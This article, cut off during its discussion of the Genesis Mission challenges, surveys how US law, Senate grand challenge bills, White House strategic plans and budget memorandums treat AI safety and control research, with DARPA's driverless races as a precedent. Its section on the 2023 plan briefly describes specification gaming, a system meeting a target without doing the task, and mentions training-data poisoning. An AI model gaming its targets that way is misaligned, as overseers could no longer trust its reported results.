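# AI safety and control research as a US federal research priority

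## How the US government names a research priority

A US federal research priority is a subject that a law, a White House memorandum or a national strategy directs agencies to favour when they plan research. One such subject is AI safety research, which aims to make artificial intelligence systems behave as intended and to find and prevent serious harm from them. These documents usually list it alongside many other subjects, including ways to make AI more capable, and listing a subject does not fund it.

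Kratsios (2026), in *Science*, a report to the President, put federal spending on research and development at about $200 billion a year. American companies spend around $700 billion. Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which coordinates research priorities across the government. A second White House office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews what each agency asks to spend. The agencies themselves choose projects and pay for them. Four come up repeatedly in AI safety:

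- The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds basic research, mostly through grants to universities.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical standards.
- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for high-risk research with military uses.
- The Department of Energy runs national laboratories and some of the country's largest supercomputers.

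### Laws, memorandums and strategies

A law is the strongest way to name a priority, but most laws that do so provide no money. Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, distinguishes authorisation laws from appropriation laws. An authorisation defines what the government may do. It can create an agency or programme, give it duties and restrict how it works. An appropriation gives an agency budget authority, the legal power to make commitments that the Treasury must then pay.

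Congress is supposed to authorise a programme before funding it. This order comes from House and Senate rules of 1837 and 1850, not the Constitution. Congress can still fund something it never authorised, because the appropriation "carries its own authorization". It can also give an authorised programme less than the authorised sum, or nothing, even where the authorising law specifies "not less than" a certain amount.

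Some laws only set a goal. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, Congress set the armed forces a goal of making one-third of their operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The bills in Congress that propose AI grand challenges would also name the challenges' subjects in law.

The research budget memorandum is a shorter-lived document. The directors of OSTP and OMB sign one for each budget, and it tells agencies which research to favour in their requests. Vought and Kratsios (2025), in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, set out five priorities, and AI is the first entry under the first of them. Their areas of emphasis begin with new AI architectures and high-performance techniques. The same sentence goes on to several subjects that safety researchers would recognise:

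- interpretability, which means explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings
- controllability and steerability, or how far people can keep a system within limits and direct what it does
- adversarial robustness, the ability to keep working correctly when someone is trying to make the system fail.

Vought and Kratsios also asked for better ways to evaluate and measure AI. Their paragraph on AI does not include the word "safety" or specify a funding amount for any of these subjects. McKenzie and Zhang (2025), in *FYI science policy briefs*, noted that the memorandum "will not directly influence federal spending".

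National strategies and challenge lists are even looser ways to name a priority. Kratsios modelled his 2026 report on *Science: The Endless Frontier*, which Vannevar Bush wrote for the White House in 1945 and which led to the creation of NSF. So a strategy can have large effects, but they take years and depend on later laws. Challenge lists are more specific. The Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, has its own list of national challenges. An executive order cannot fund such a programme, and under House rules it does not by itself authorise an appropriation.

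### One priority through a budget year

The example below is interpretability in fiscal year 2027, which runs from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027. Work on that year's budget started long before it began. The dates below apply the usual calendar in the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (2025), though some of them slip in practice.

| Step | Usual date for fiscal year 2027 | Who decides |
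|---|---|---|
| Planning begins | Spring 2025 | OMB and the agencies |
| Agencies send requests to OMB | September 2025 | Each agency |
| OMB reviews the requests | September 2025 to early 2026 | OMB, with the President |
| The President's budget goes to Congress | First Monday of February 2026 | The President |
| Congress passes appropriations | By 1 October 2026 | Congress |
| OMB releases funds and agencies make awards | From 1 October 2026 | OMB, then each agency |

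Vought and Kratsios signed their memorandum on 23 September 2025. Agencies usually submit their budget requests that month, so many requests for 2027 were probably close to finished. The directors signed the following year's memorandum two months earlier in the year, on 21 July 2026.

Interpretability can lose its funding at the first step, inside the agency, because no rule requires an agency to request money for every subject in the memorandum. The memorandum for fiscal year 2028, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), asks agencies to account for its guidance only "as appropriate". Agencies must also keep their budget requests under a ceiling. For fiscal year 2019, OMB told them to request no more in total than the previous budget had planned for that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025).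 Under such a ceiling, an agency can pay for a new subject only by taking money from an older one.

OMB's programme examiners next review each request, may hold hearings, and pass recommendations up to the OMB director and the President. OMB then tells each agency the funding level it has approved, a step that officials call passback. That level may be lower than the request, and OMB may attach policy changes. An agency can appeal to the director, to a group of officials or in some cases to the President. The OMB director signed the memorandum naming the subject, which helps, but he also endorsed many others, from missile defence to polar research.

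The President recommends a budget, but Congress need not adopt it. Each chamber has twelve appropriations subcommittees, and each subcommittee writes one bill. The commerce, justice and science bill funds NSF and NIST, the defence bill funds DARPA, and the energy and water bill funds the Department of Energy, so no single subcommittee decides how much the government spends on interpretability.

The word is also unlikely to appear in any of the bills. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) explains that Congress typically gives each account, such as an agency's research and development account, one lump sum. Committees put their more detailed wishes into written reports, which agencies tend to heed but are not bound by. The executive branch generally may not refuse to spend what Congress has appropriated, but that rule protects only the account and its stated purposes. An agency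 could lawfully spend its whole research account and put nothing into interpretability.

If Congress has not passed a spending bill by 1 October, it can pass a continuing resolution, which temporarily keeps existing programmes running but does little for a subject that has no programme yet.

The funding for a programme can still change after Congress appropriates money. OMB releases the money in portions, often by quarter, and agencies divide it among their programmes. Agencies have limited authority to shift funds to another purpose within an account (reprogramming) or to another account (a transfer). The President may temporarily withhold funds or ask Congress to cancel them.

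An agency that still has money for the subject publishes a call for proposals, reviews the submissions and makes awards. NSF did this for AI safety in 2023 with its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme. NSF wrote in the call that safety requires more than better accuracy, efficiency and scale, because systems must also withstand extreme events and be monitored for anomalous and unsafe behaviour. In October 2023 it announced awards of $10.9 million. Some of the programme's money came from Open Philanthropy, a private funder, which recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for it to pass on to researchers. NSF has since archived the call.

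Grants are also less secure after they are awarded than they used to be. McKenzie and Zhang report that an executive order of August 2025 gives political appointees the final decision on grants and makes peer review by other scientists advisory. The order also requires science agencies to permit "termination for convenience", which lets the government end a grant without finding fault. More than 50 scientific and medical organisations asked Congress to block key parts of the order. The administration had already ended thousands of grants, saying they did not match agency priorities. Being on a White House list may therefore help to protect a subject's grants, but they could be at risk if a later list drops the subject.

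### Grand challenges and the driverless vehicle races

A grand challenge is a hard, specific research goal that a government announces publicly to attract many teams, often with a prize. Unlike a grant, which pays researchers for work they propose to do, a prize pays only those who reach the goal, by whatever method.

DARPA's races for driverless vehicles are the best-known American example. By 2002, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, more than a decade of military funding had produced only "a few slow and clumsy prototypes". Congress had authorised DARPA to award up to $10 million a year in prizes, and the agency decided to use them for driverless ground vehicles to support the goal Congress had set for 2015.

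The first race took place in the Mojave Desert on 13 March 2004. DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cover a 142-mile course in under ten hours with no human control. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished, so DARPA awarded no prize. The best of them, from Carnegie Mellon University, got about seven miles before it took a hairpin turn too fast. DARPA announced a second contest the next day (DARPA, 2014).

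For the race of 8 October 2005, the agency doubled the prize to $2 million, set a 132-mile desert course and kept the ten-hour limit. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that it had received 195 applications, up from 106 the year before. Staff watched videos of the vehicles, visited 118 teams and held a week of trials, and 23 vehicles reached the start. Five completed the course, four of them within the limit. Stanley, a modified Volkswagen from Stanford University, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the next vehicle. All but one of the 23 went further than the best vehicle of 2004.

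The two courses differed, so the distances are not an exact measure of progress, but an easier route is unlikely to explain a gain from seven miles to 132 in nineteen months. The longer-term effects are less certain. *Grand Challenge*, a page in DARPA's own history, credits the races with helping to create the research community behind later driverless cars. DARPA has an interest in that account, and there is no way to know what would have happened without the races.

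DARPA spent about $7.8 million on running the 2005 event, on top of the $2 million prize, which it funded from an existing budget line for land warfare technology. The teams paid for their own vehicles, often with help from sponsors, because the rules barred them from charging expenses to a government contract. This shifted much of the financial risk onto the entrants, but DARPA still needed appropriated money to hold the contest.

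### What safety and controls mean

While ordinary AI research focuses on how well a system performs its task on average, AI safety research studies what happens when inputs are unusual, when someone is trying to mislead the system, or when the system pursues an aim its makers did not intend. It includes building systems that fail less often or less harmfully, testing them for dangerous behaviour before release, and explaining why they behave as they do. It overlaps with ordinary engineering, since a more reliable system is often more useful, and people disagree about where to draw the line between them.

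Controls are technical and organisational measures that limit, monitor, correct or stop an AI system in use. They do not depend on the system being well made. In DARPA's 2005 race, for example, every vehicle carried an emergency stop that staff could trigger by radio. A crewed vehicle followed each one along the route, a command centre tracked them all, and the crew or the centre halted a vehicle if they saw danger developing. For an AI model that works through software, the equivalents include limits on which files and networks it can reach, logs of its actions, a requirement that a person approve certain steps, and a reliable way to shut it down.

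The way to show that a system is safe depends heavily on what the system is for. A driverless vehicle or a program that looks for one disease in X-ray images has a defined job, so its makers can list the main hazards, decide what counts as a failure and test under realistic conditions. Doctors can compare the X-ray program's answers with confirmed diagnoses. DARPA found that vehicles that did well on a 2.5-mile test track with a narrow gate, a steep slope and a tunnel that blocked satellite signals also tended to do well in the desert. Such results hold only within limits. DARPA told Congress that a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments "remains a challenge", citing towns and pedestrians in particular.

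A general-purpose model has no such defined job. The same model may write software, answer medical questions, summarise contracts and operate other programs. Its developer cannot list in advance everything people will ask of it, so testers can only sample its behaviour. A model that passes tests as a medical assistant may still help an attacker break into a network. Researchers therefore also study properties that should matter across many uses, such as whether they can read the model's internal workings and whether it stays within its instructions. Interpretability and controllability belong mainly to this second kind of work, while reliability testing serves both. An agency told only to fund "AI safety" could spend all the money on studies of driverless braking or medical imaging and never fund work on a general-purpose model.

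## Safety and controls in the grand challenge bills in Congress

Two bills in Congress would name AI safety in law as a possible subject for grand challenges. Neither has passed, and neither would require an agency to run a competition on safety.

The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act is the broader of the two bills. Most of it concerns testing and standards, and one section deals with grand challenges. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced it in April 2024 with Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, and two other senators. About two weeks later, Senators Cory Booker, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich introduced the AI Grand Challenges Act, which is almost entirely about prizes.

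### The wording of the Future of AI Innovation Act

Section 202 of the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178) contains the phrase "safety and controls for artificial intelligence applications". The official print of December 2024 includes both the text introduced in April and the Commerce Committee's proposed replacement. Both versions contain the phrase, but the duties in the surrounding text are very different.

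The April text sets out this process:

1. Within a year of enactment, the OSTP director must establish a list of priorities for federal grand challenges in AI. The director works through the National Science and Technology Council and a committee of agencies provided for in a 2020 law on AI, and consults industry, civil society and academia.
2. The priorities must seek to speed up the development of AI systems in the United States. They must also stimulate research and commercialisation that solves or advances "specific, well-defined, and measurable challenges".
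3. Each agency on the committee, alone or with others, must then start at least one prize competition, challenge-based acquisition or other research investment that fits the list. This applies only if Congress provides the money.
4. Within a year of the list, agencies must announce at least three such investments between them.

If the April text had become law in December 2024, OSTP's list would have been due by December 2025 and the three investments by December 2026 at the latest.

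The list itself was therefore compulsory, but its contents were not. It "may include" the subjects named in the bill, which fall into five groups:

- problems in microelectronics
- long-term advances in computing and AI
- AI for advanced manufacturing
- AI for particular sectors of the economy, with ships as the example
- AI for border security, including the detection of fentanyl.

Safety and controls are the last of eight items in the group on computing and AI. The other seven are new algorithms, computing capability, generative AI for design, light-based processors and networks, the chemistry and physics of new materials, energy use, and cryptographic records of where content came from. The drafters joined all eight with "or" and presented them as ways to promote advances in technology. An OSTP director could leave safety off the list and still meet the legal duty. Even if the director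 included it, agencies could spend all their money on the other subjects.

Agencies would also have had to ensure that each competition or investment helped US economic competitiveness and benefited US industry. Research on reliability would probably pass that test, because companies can sell a more dependable product. Research on stopping a system or limiting what it can do is harder to justify on those grounds, because its main benefit may be preventing harm.

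The April text defines sixteen terms, including red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws) and watermarking, but not "safety", "controls" or "applications". The phrase would cover both a reliable way to shut down a general-purpose model and a better emergency brake for a warehouse robot. If anything, the word "applications" suggests finished products like the robot.

### What the committee changed

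The committee's version gave safety-related subjects more room on the list but removed most of the obligation to act on it. The number of groups rose from five to nine. One new group is "explainability and mechanistic interpretability"; mechanistic interpretability is work to trace a model's behaviour to particular internal components. The other three are cybersecurity for AI systems and algorithms that count as intellectual property, AI for science, and the modernisation of old government software.

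The U.S. Senate committee's text made most of the duties optional. Under it, OSTP and the interagency committee "may" establish a prize programme. The April text required every agency on the interagency committee to invest, but the Senate committee's text names only the Department of Commerce, the Department of Transportation and NSF, which "may" each hold competitions. It also removes the minimum of three announced investments, and the whole section would expire five years after enactment.

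The drafting is also careless in places. The sentence about the priority list has neither "shall" nor "may" before its verb, so it is unclear whether the list is compulsory. The prize programme is optional in the sentence that creates it but "required" in a later line. Some duties are clear. OSTP, NIST, DARPA and an outside advisory committee would each have had to select grand challenges, and OSTP would have had to publish a problem statement, targets, success measures and a method of checking results for each one, even though no agency was bound to hold the contests.

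Under the committee's proposal, the Comptroller General, who heads the audit office of Congress, would also have studied whether federal prizes in general produce technology that would not otherwise exist, and whether a grant or contract could have done as well.

The firmest commitments to safety work were outside the grand challenge section. The April version of the bill required a proposed AI Safety Institute to conduct "measurement research" into the safety, interpretability and other properties of models. The committee removed that requirement and gave the institute narrower tasks, such as assessing systems and cataloguing existing ways to measure them. The committee's version did include a compulsory testing programme that would prioritise finding security weaknesses. Its subjects include models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own, and chemical, biological and nuclear hazards.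 Supporters of safety research would have gained more from that programme than from a place on an optional prize list.

### The AI Grand Challenges Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* would make NSF solely responsible for a prize programme. Its director would have twelve months from enactment to establish the programme in coordination with the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. The need to coordinate with the committee could cause delay. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reported in February 2026 that the committee had not met in public since President Trump took office.

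The director must consult OSTP and seek public input before selecting challenges, and may also consult NIST, DARPA and other agencies. For each challenge, NSF must publish a specific problem statement, the process, clear targets, success measures and a way to validate results. The committee's version of the Cantwell-Young bill has similar rules.

The challenges must fall in "1 or more" of sixteen categories, which the bill letters from (A) to (P). Categories (A) to (O) are fields such as national security, health, energy, agriculture, materials science and disaster preparedness. Category (P) covers problems in AI itself and names eight of them:

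- robustness
- interpretability
- explainability
- transparency
- safety
- privacy
- content provenance, or records of where a piece of content came from
- bias mitigation.

The bill does not mention controls, though a contest on robustness or safety could include them.

The only compulsory subject is the deadliest forms of cancer, on which NSF must establish at least one challenge within a year of enactment, with at least $10 million in cash for each winner. In every other contest, each winner must receive at least $1 million, the amount DARPA offered for its 2004 desert race. A one-page summary from Sen. Cory Booker's office, *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), describes the $1 million as a minimum for each competition, but in the bill itself it applies to each winner, so a contest with three winners would cost at least $3 million in prizes alone. NSF could offer more than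 $50 million if it met extra requirements in the Stevenson-Wydler Act, the 1980 law under which agencies run prize competitions. Individual winners must be US citizens or permanent residents, and companies must have their main place of business in the United States.

The bill does not authorise a specific sum, but it lets NSF request and accept money from other agencies, state and local governments, companies and nonprofit organisations. NSF must not consider these contributions when it picks winners, but the bill does not stop it from considering them when it picks prize subjects. A foundation concerned about AI safety could offer to fund a safety prize, much as Open Philanthropy contributed to NSF's safety grants in 2023, and a farm machinery maker could offer to fund a prize in agriculture.

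### Could NSF comply without a safety prize?

NSF could comply with the bill without running a challenge on AI safety or controls. It would have to set up a programme that awards prizes in at least one category, and run at least one cancer challenge. The cancer challenge alone might meet both requirements, because health is one of the sixteen categories. But the bill refers to the cancer challenge separately from those the director selects, which suggests that its drafters expected at least one more. That extra challenge could be about crop disease or the supply of spare parts.

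To hold a safety prize, the director would have to choose category (P) and then choose safety over the seven other subjects in it. The bill defines only the term "Director" and does not specify what kind of safety the prize would reward, so a contest for safer delivery robots might qualify.

The requirement for clear targets could also steer NSF towards subjects other than safety. The success of a cancer-detection program is easier to measure than the safety of a general-purpose model, and an official who must publish success measures for every challenge has some reason to start with the easier ones.

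However, the bill's categories are broad enough to allow safety research under another heading. NSF could hold a cybersecurity contest on defending AI models against attack, or a national security contest on testing models for knowledge useful in making weapons. The NSF director would have ample legal authority to support such research but would not be required to.

The table compares the grand challenge provisions of the two bills.

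| | Future of AI Innovation Act, April 2024 text | Future of AI Innovation Act, committee version | AI Grand Challenges Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the subjects | OSTP director, through a council and a committee of agencies | OSTP and the committee of agencies; NIST, DARPA and others also select challenges | NSF director |
| Deadline after enactment | One year for the list, then one more for three investments | One year for an optional programme | One year for the programme and the cancer challenge |
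| Wording | "Safety and controls for artificial intelligence applications" | The same, with interpretability as a separate priority | "Safety", beside interpretability, robustness and five other subjects |
| Place of safety | Last of eight items in one of five groups | Last of eight items in one of nine groups | Fifth of eight items in the last of sixteen categories |
| Who runs competitions | Agencies on the committee | Commerce, Transportation and NSF | NSF |
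| Duty to act | Agencies must invest, by prize or other means, if they have the money | None; competitions are optional | NSF must run a prize programme, including a cancer challenge |
| Duty to cover safety | None | None | None |
| Minimum prize | None | None | $1 million per winner, or $10 million for cancer |
| Money | Depends on appropriations | Depends on appropriations | No sum; NSF may accept outside money |
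| Expiry | None | Five years after enactment | None |

### Sponsors' reasons and opponents' objections

The sponsors of both bills argued for them mainly as ways to promote innovation and compete with other countries. The Senate Commerce Committee announced its approval of the Future of AI Innovation Act in a press release, *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. Its paragraph on grand challenges covers computing, microelectronics, manufacturing, ship propulsion and drug detection, but not safety. The senators talked about risk mainly when discussing the AI Safety Institute and its voluntary standards. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said the bill would let the institute develop research and standards without the country losing its lead. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, stressed new materials, regulatory barriers and border security.

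Booker's summary of the AI Grand Challenges Act likewise mentions bias mitigation, content provenance and explainability from category (P) but not safety. In a statement from Booker's office, Representative Ted Lieu came closest to a safety argument, saying that leading in AI would allow the country to ensure that "strong safeguards are built in". Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, complained that too much private money goes into tools that mainly make harmful content possible and automate good jobs. That argument could justify public prizes for safety, since companies may neglect unprofitable research, but Heinrich used it to support work on rare diseases and the electricity grid. These statements give an NSF director little reason to put safety first.

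Opposition to the Future of AI Innovation Act focused on the AI Safety Institute. Ted Cruz of Texas, then the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments, including one to replace the entire bill, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). At the committee's meeting on 31 July 2024, he objected that the bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute run by White House political officials", MeriTalk reported. He complained that the bill would make permanent the powers President Biden had given NIST in an executive order on AI.

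Cruz also proposed an amendment to rescind that order. The committee blocked the amendment 14–12 along party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). Cantwell answered that the order was not in any of the bills before the committee.

He had more success with an amendment against certain agency policies on race and sex. Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances* reported that the amendment would bar federal guidance that AI should be "designed in an equitable way". It doesn't directly affect safety prizes, but it suggests a problem for category (P) of the other bill, which includes both safety and bias mitigation. An NSF director might avoid the whole category to stay out of the dispute over such policies.

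The committee then approved the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed it that week. The grand challenges seem to have caused little argument. *Future of AI Innovation* (2024), a review by the think tank American Action Forum, counted them among the bill's positive steps but warned that many of the bill's proposals had possible drawbacks.

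### Where the bills stand

The 2024 version of the Future of AI Innovation Act lapsed, as unfinished bills do, when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. The committee had pulled it from a meeting in May, and DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* noted after the July vote that very little time would be left for a vote of the full Senate. Cantwell formally reported the bill on 18 December 2024, by which time it had nine sponsors, including the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer.

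Senators Young, Cantwell, Blackburn and Hickenlooper introduced a new version, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), on 26 February 2026. Section 202 again covers federal grand challenges in AI. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* described the bill's prize competitions as a way to speed up industry's AI work by combining AI with other new technologies, such as quantum computing.

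The new bill replaces the AI Safety Institute with a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the name that the Commerce Department adopted in 2025. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) attributed that change to the administration's "move away from AI safety". The bill still covers safety to some extent. It would have the centre examine safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, which was not among the institute's functions in 2024. It also keeps the compulsory testing programme, but drops the section of the 2024 bill that prohibited certain agency policies on AI.

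The last action BillTrack50 (2026) recorded on S. 3952 was an order on 19 March 2026 for a star print, a corrected reprint of the bill.

The AI Grand Challenges Act has made less progress. The first version went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 1 May 2024, according to LegiScan's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2024* (2024), and never left it. Its sponsors reintroduced the bill on 9 February 2026, with Lieu and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, leading a companion bill in the House. In June 2026, the American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action on the Senate bill, S. 3809, beyond its introduction. The House bill, H.R. 7434, was then before the House science committee.

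### Other proposals in 2026

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of a much larger bill, the nearly 270-page Great American AI Act. It approaches safety through testing and reporting. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would require the Department of Energy, NIST and NSF to set up a testing programme in which public and private laboratories evaluate AI systems together. It would also give the Commerce Department's testing centre a basis in law and require large developers to report critical safety incidents. Obernolte and Trahan released the draft for comment and had not yet introduced it as a bill.

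Cantwell has since moved beyond her 2024 bill, in which all the standards were voluntary. The committee's version of that bill expressly gave the director of NIST, who would have set up the AI Safety Institute, no new enforcement powers. On 7 October 2026 she published six principles for future laws and executive action on the most advanced AI, with catastrophic risks among her concerns. Stiffler (2026) reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* that the principles include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers.

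## Where AI safety stands on the White House's lists

Neither grand challenge bill has become law, so agencies still take their AI research priorities mainly from White House lists. Six of these lists appeared between May 2023 and August 2026. The first has a chapter on AI safety, and the next two each have a short passage on it. Two lists from the summer of 2026 omit AI safety, but another, published that August, has two entries on it.

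### The strategic plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023

The National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan sets priorities for federal agencies' AI research. The White House issued versions in 2016, under President Obama, and in 2019, under President Trump. The Biden administration's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* kept eight existing strategies and added a ninth on international collaboration. Strategy 4, on the safety and security of AI systems, was one of the eight, so it predates the Biden administration.

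The 2023 plan splits Strategy 4 into two parts. The first, "Building Safe AI", calls for safety-focused methods of creating, evaluating, deploying and monitoring AI. They include:

- formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system stays within set limits
- ways to test an AI component both separately and inside a larger system, where parts that work alone can interact badly
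- tools that would let researchers outside the richest organisations examine very large models.

This part of the plan also covers long-term risks. One is existential risk, the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, could threaten humanity's survival. Another is specification gaming, in which a system learns to meet a numerical target without doing the intended task. For example, a customer service program scored on how quickly it closes complaints might learn to close them without answering them. The White House wrote that such risks were difficult to quantify and needed more research.

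The second part, "Securing AI", deals with deliberate attacks. An attacker might corrupt a model's training data, or make changes to an image that people cannot see but that alter how the system interprets it. Attackers could also tamper with the few software tools that most AI developers use. The plan calls for better red-teaming and for metrics of goal alignment, meaning how closely a system's goals match those its makers intended.

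Other parts of the plan favour more capable AI. Strategy 1 calls for agencies to work towards general-purpose systems. It also calls for safety research on foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. The research topics are false and biased output, resistance to attack, ways of explaining what a model produces, and safeguards.

OSTP had asked the public for advice on the plan in February 2022 and received more than 60 responses. Most respondents raised either the safety and security of AI or its ethical, legal and social effects. These people and organisations chose to write in, so they may not represent AI researchers as a whole.

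### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The second Trump administration published its *2025 AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan starts from the position that America must have "the most powerful AI systems in the world". Of its two neighbouring passages on fundamental AI research, the first favours investment in new approaches that make AI more capable, and the second calls for breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness.

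The argument for the second passage is that with better interpretability, control and robustness, the government could use AI more fully in national security. Engineers know in general how large language models work, but they often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. That makes any one system hard to predict, and so hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake.

In 2023 the White House was concerned with harm that AI systems might cause, including existential risk. The 2025 passage is about AI that the armed forces cannot rely on. Much of the same research would address both concerns, such as methods for reading a model's internal workings. But the difference could affect which projects agencies choose. For instance, work on specification gaming in future systems is easier to justify under the 2023 plan than as an aid to using today's models in the field.

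The White House recommended three actions on these subjects:

- DARPA should lead a technology programme on interpretability, AI control systems and adversarial robustness. Its partners would be NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre.
- A new national strategic plan for AI research should give priority to the same three subjects.
- Several agencies and universities should organise a hackathon in which academic researchers test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use, and security flaws.

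A separate passage covers evaluation. NIST, the Department of Energy, NSF and other science agencies would support the science of measuring AI models, and CAISI would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. The Department of Energy and NSF would also invest in testbeds, secure and realistic settings for testing AI systems. Testbeds could improve safety, but the White House also wanted them to help researchers bring new systems to market.

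*White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, described the plan's goals as nonbinding. The three actions on interpretability, control and robustness have no budgets or deadlines, but they name the agencies responsible, so Congress and the public can at least check whether DARPA started its programme.

Some of the plan's research agenda also has support in Congress. An earlier report from a House group that included Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Grand Challenges Act, made 89 recommendations. In background material for a hearing on the plan, the House Science Committee (2026) found that many of them matched the Action Plan, and gave AI evaluation as one example.

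### The successor to the 2023 plan

In the Action Plan, the White House described the new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which OSTP would lead, as "forthcoming". The plan was to give priority both to making AI more capable and to interpretability, control and robustness, so it could have shown how the administration weighed capability against the other three.

Indirect evidence suggests that OSTP had not published the successor by August 2026. Kratsios and Vought do not mention such a plan in the research budget memorandum of July 2026, which instead puts into effect the recommendations of Kratsios's report to the President. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, does not mention one either, although it cites both the memorandum and the Action Plan. Both documents would probably have cited a finished plan for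 AI research.

If so, agencies have no current plan that covers safety research in as much detail as Strategy 4 of the 2023 plan did. The 2023 plan came from the Biden administration, whose main executive order on AI President Trump has rescinded, so officials have little to gain by citing it in a budget request.

### From the 2027 memorandum to the 2028 memorandum

Two months after the Action Plan came out, Vought and Kratsios included versions of its three subjects in one budget document, the research budget memorandum for fiscal year 2027. They also included AI resilience and security, and gave reliability, accuracy and robustness as examples of what better evaluation methods should measure.

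The White House also listed applied uses of AI, including scientific discovery, nuclear energy, quantum research, space, and robots and self-driving cars. In the defence sections, it asked for "trusted autonomy" in missile defence and in space. A commander could not trust an autonomous system without some of the research in the AI paragraph, but the White House did not ask for that research in the defence sections.

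The fiscal year 2028 memorandum by Kratsios and Vought does not name AI evaluation or any of the Action Plan's three subjects as a research topic.

Part of the reason may be the 2028 memorandum's structure. It starts with five broad fields of science, whereas the 2027 memorandum had a paragraph for each technology. The entry for mathematics and computer science covers algorithms, cryptography, statistics and the foundations of high-performance computing, but not machine learning, the method behind today's AI models. The entry does include "the mathematics of optimization and control", but "control" here refers to an older field that engineers use to keep machines such as aircraft and power plants operating as intended. Some of its methods may help with AI, but the memorandum does not mention this.

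AI appears mainly as a tool for other sciences. The Genesis Mission is the first of six national missions, with the aim of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Kratsios and Vought ask agencies to treat support for it as "a central R&D priority" and to fund four kinds of work:

- research that uses AI as a new instrument of discovery
- AI models for particular scientific fields
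- scientific data for training AI
- AI systems connected directly to laboratory equipment.

In the last of these, AI systems would think of hypotheses, run experiments, interpret the results and try again in real time. The memorandum calls for robots, automated laboratories and common data formats to support this, but not for research on how staff would monitor or stop such a system.

Kratsios gave some of the reasoning in his report to the President. One of the report's four main goals is to prepare American research for AI, and in his introductory letter he warns that outdated institutions will slow down even the most capable models. Someone with that concern will look first for ways to remove delays, and checks on AI systems can look like another delay, even if they prevent serious mistakes.

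In the memorandum, Kratsios and Vought told agencies that, because companies invest so much in AI, they should favour work that industry is unlikely to do on its own. They also wrote that the Genesis Mission would speed up science "rather than crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". That sentence, the memorandum's best-known on private investment, describes the design of one programme and does not forbid agencies to fund AI research.

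That instruction could help or hurt safety research, depending on whether officials think companies already do enough of it. The opening pages may help more. In them, Kratsios and Vought say government has an advantage over industry in research whose benefits are distant, widely shared and hard to turn into profit. Research on preventing rare but serious AI failures fits that description well. They also encourage agencies to make "gap maps", which compare what an agency funds with the unsolved problems in its field, and to fund the most neglected problems. An agency could list AI safety as a gap.

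Both memorandums matter now because agencies are in fiscal year 2027 and are preparing for the next. The White House named interpretability as a priority for 2027 but not for the following year, so a second year of funding could be harder to justify for a programme that starts with 2027 money.

### The Genesis Mission challenges

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* lists 33 challenges in five groups: four on health, five on industry, seven on infrastructure and energy, eight on scientific discovery and nine on threats to national security. None of the challenges has AI safety in its title or as its subject.

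OSTP coordinates the mission, and more than 15 federal agencies developed the challenges. The agencies looked for important problems where AI could change how fast scientists work and which questions they can answer. The published list omits how agencies ranked their proposals and which ones they rejected, so readers cannot tell from it whether any agency suggested a challenge on AI safety.

Each entry has four parts, which give some idea of what a proposal had to show: a challenge, an "AI Solution", a justification and a national impact. The justification usually describes the data, laboratories, computers or experts the government can contribute. In the fusion energy entry, for example, the Department of Energy points to its experimental facilities and supercomputers.

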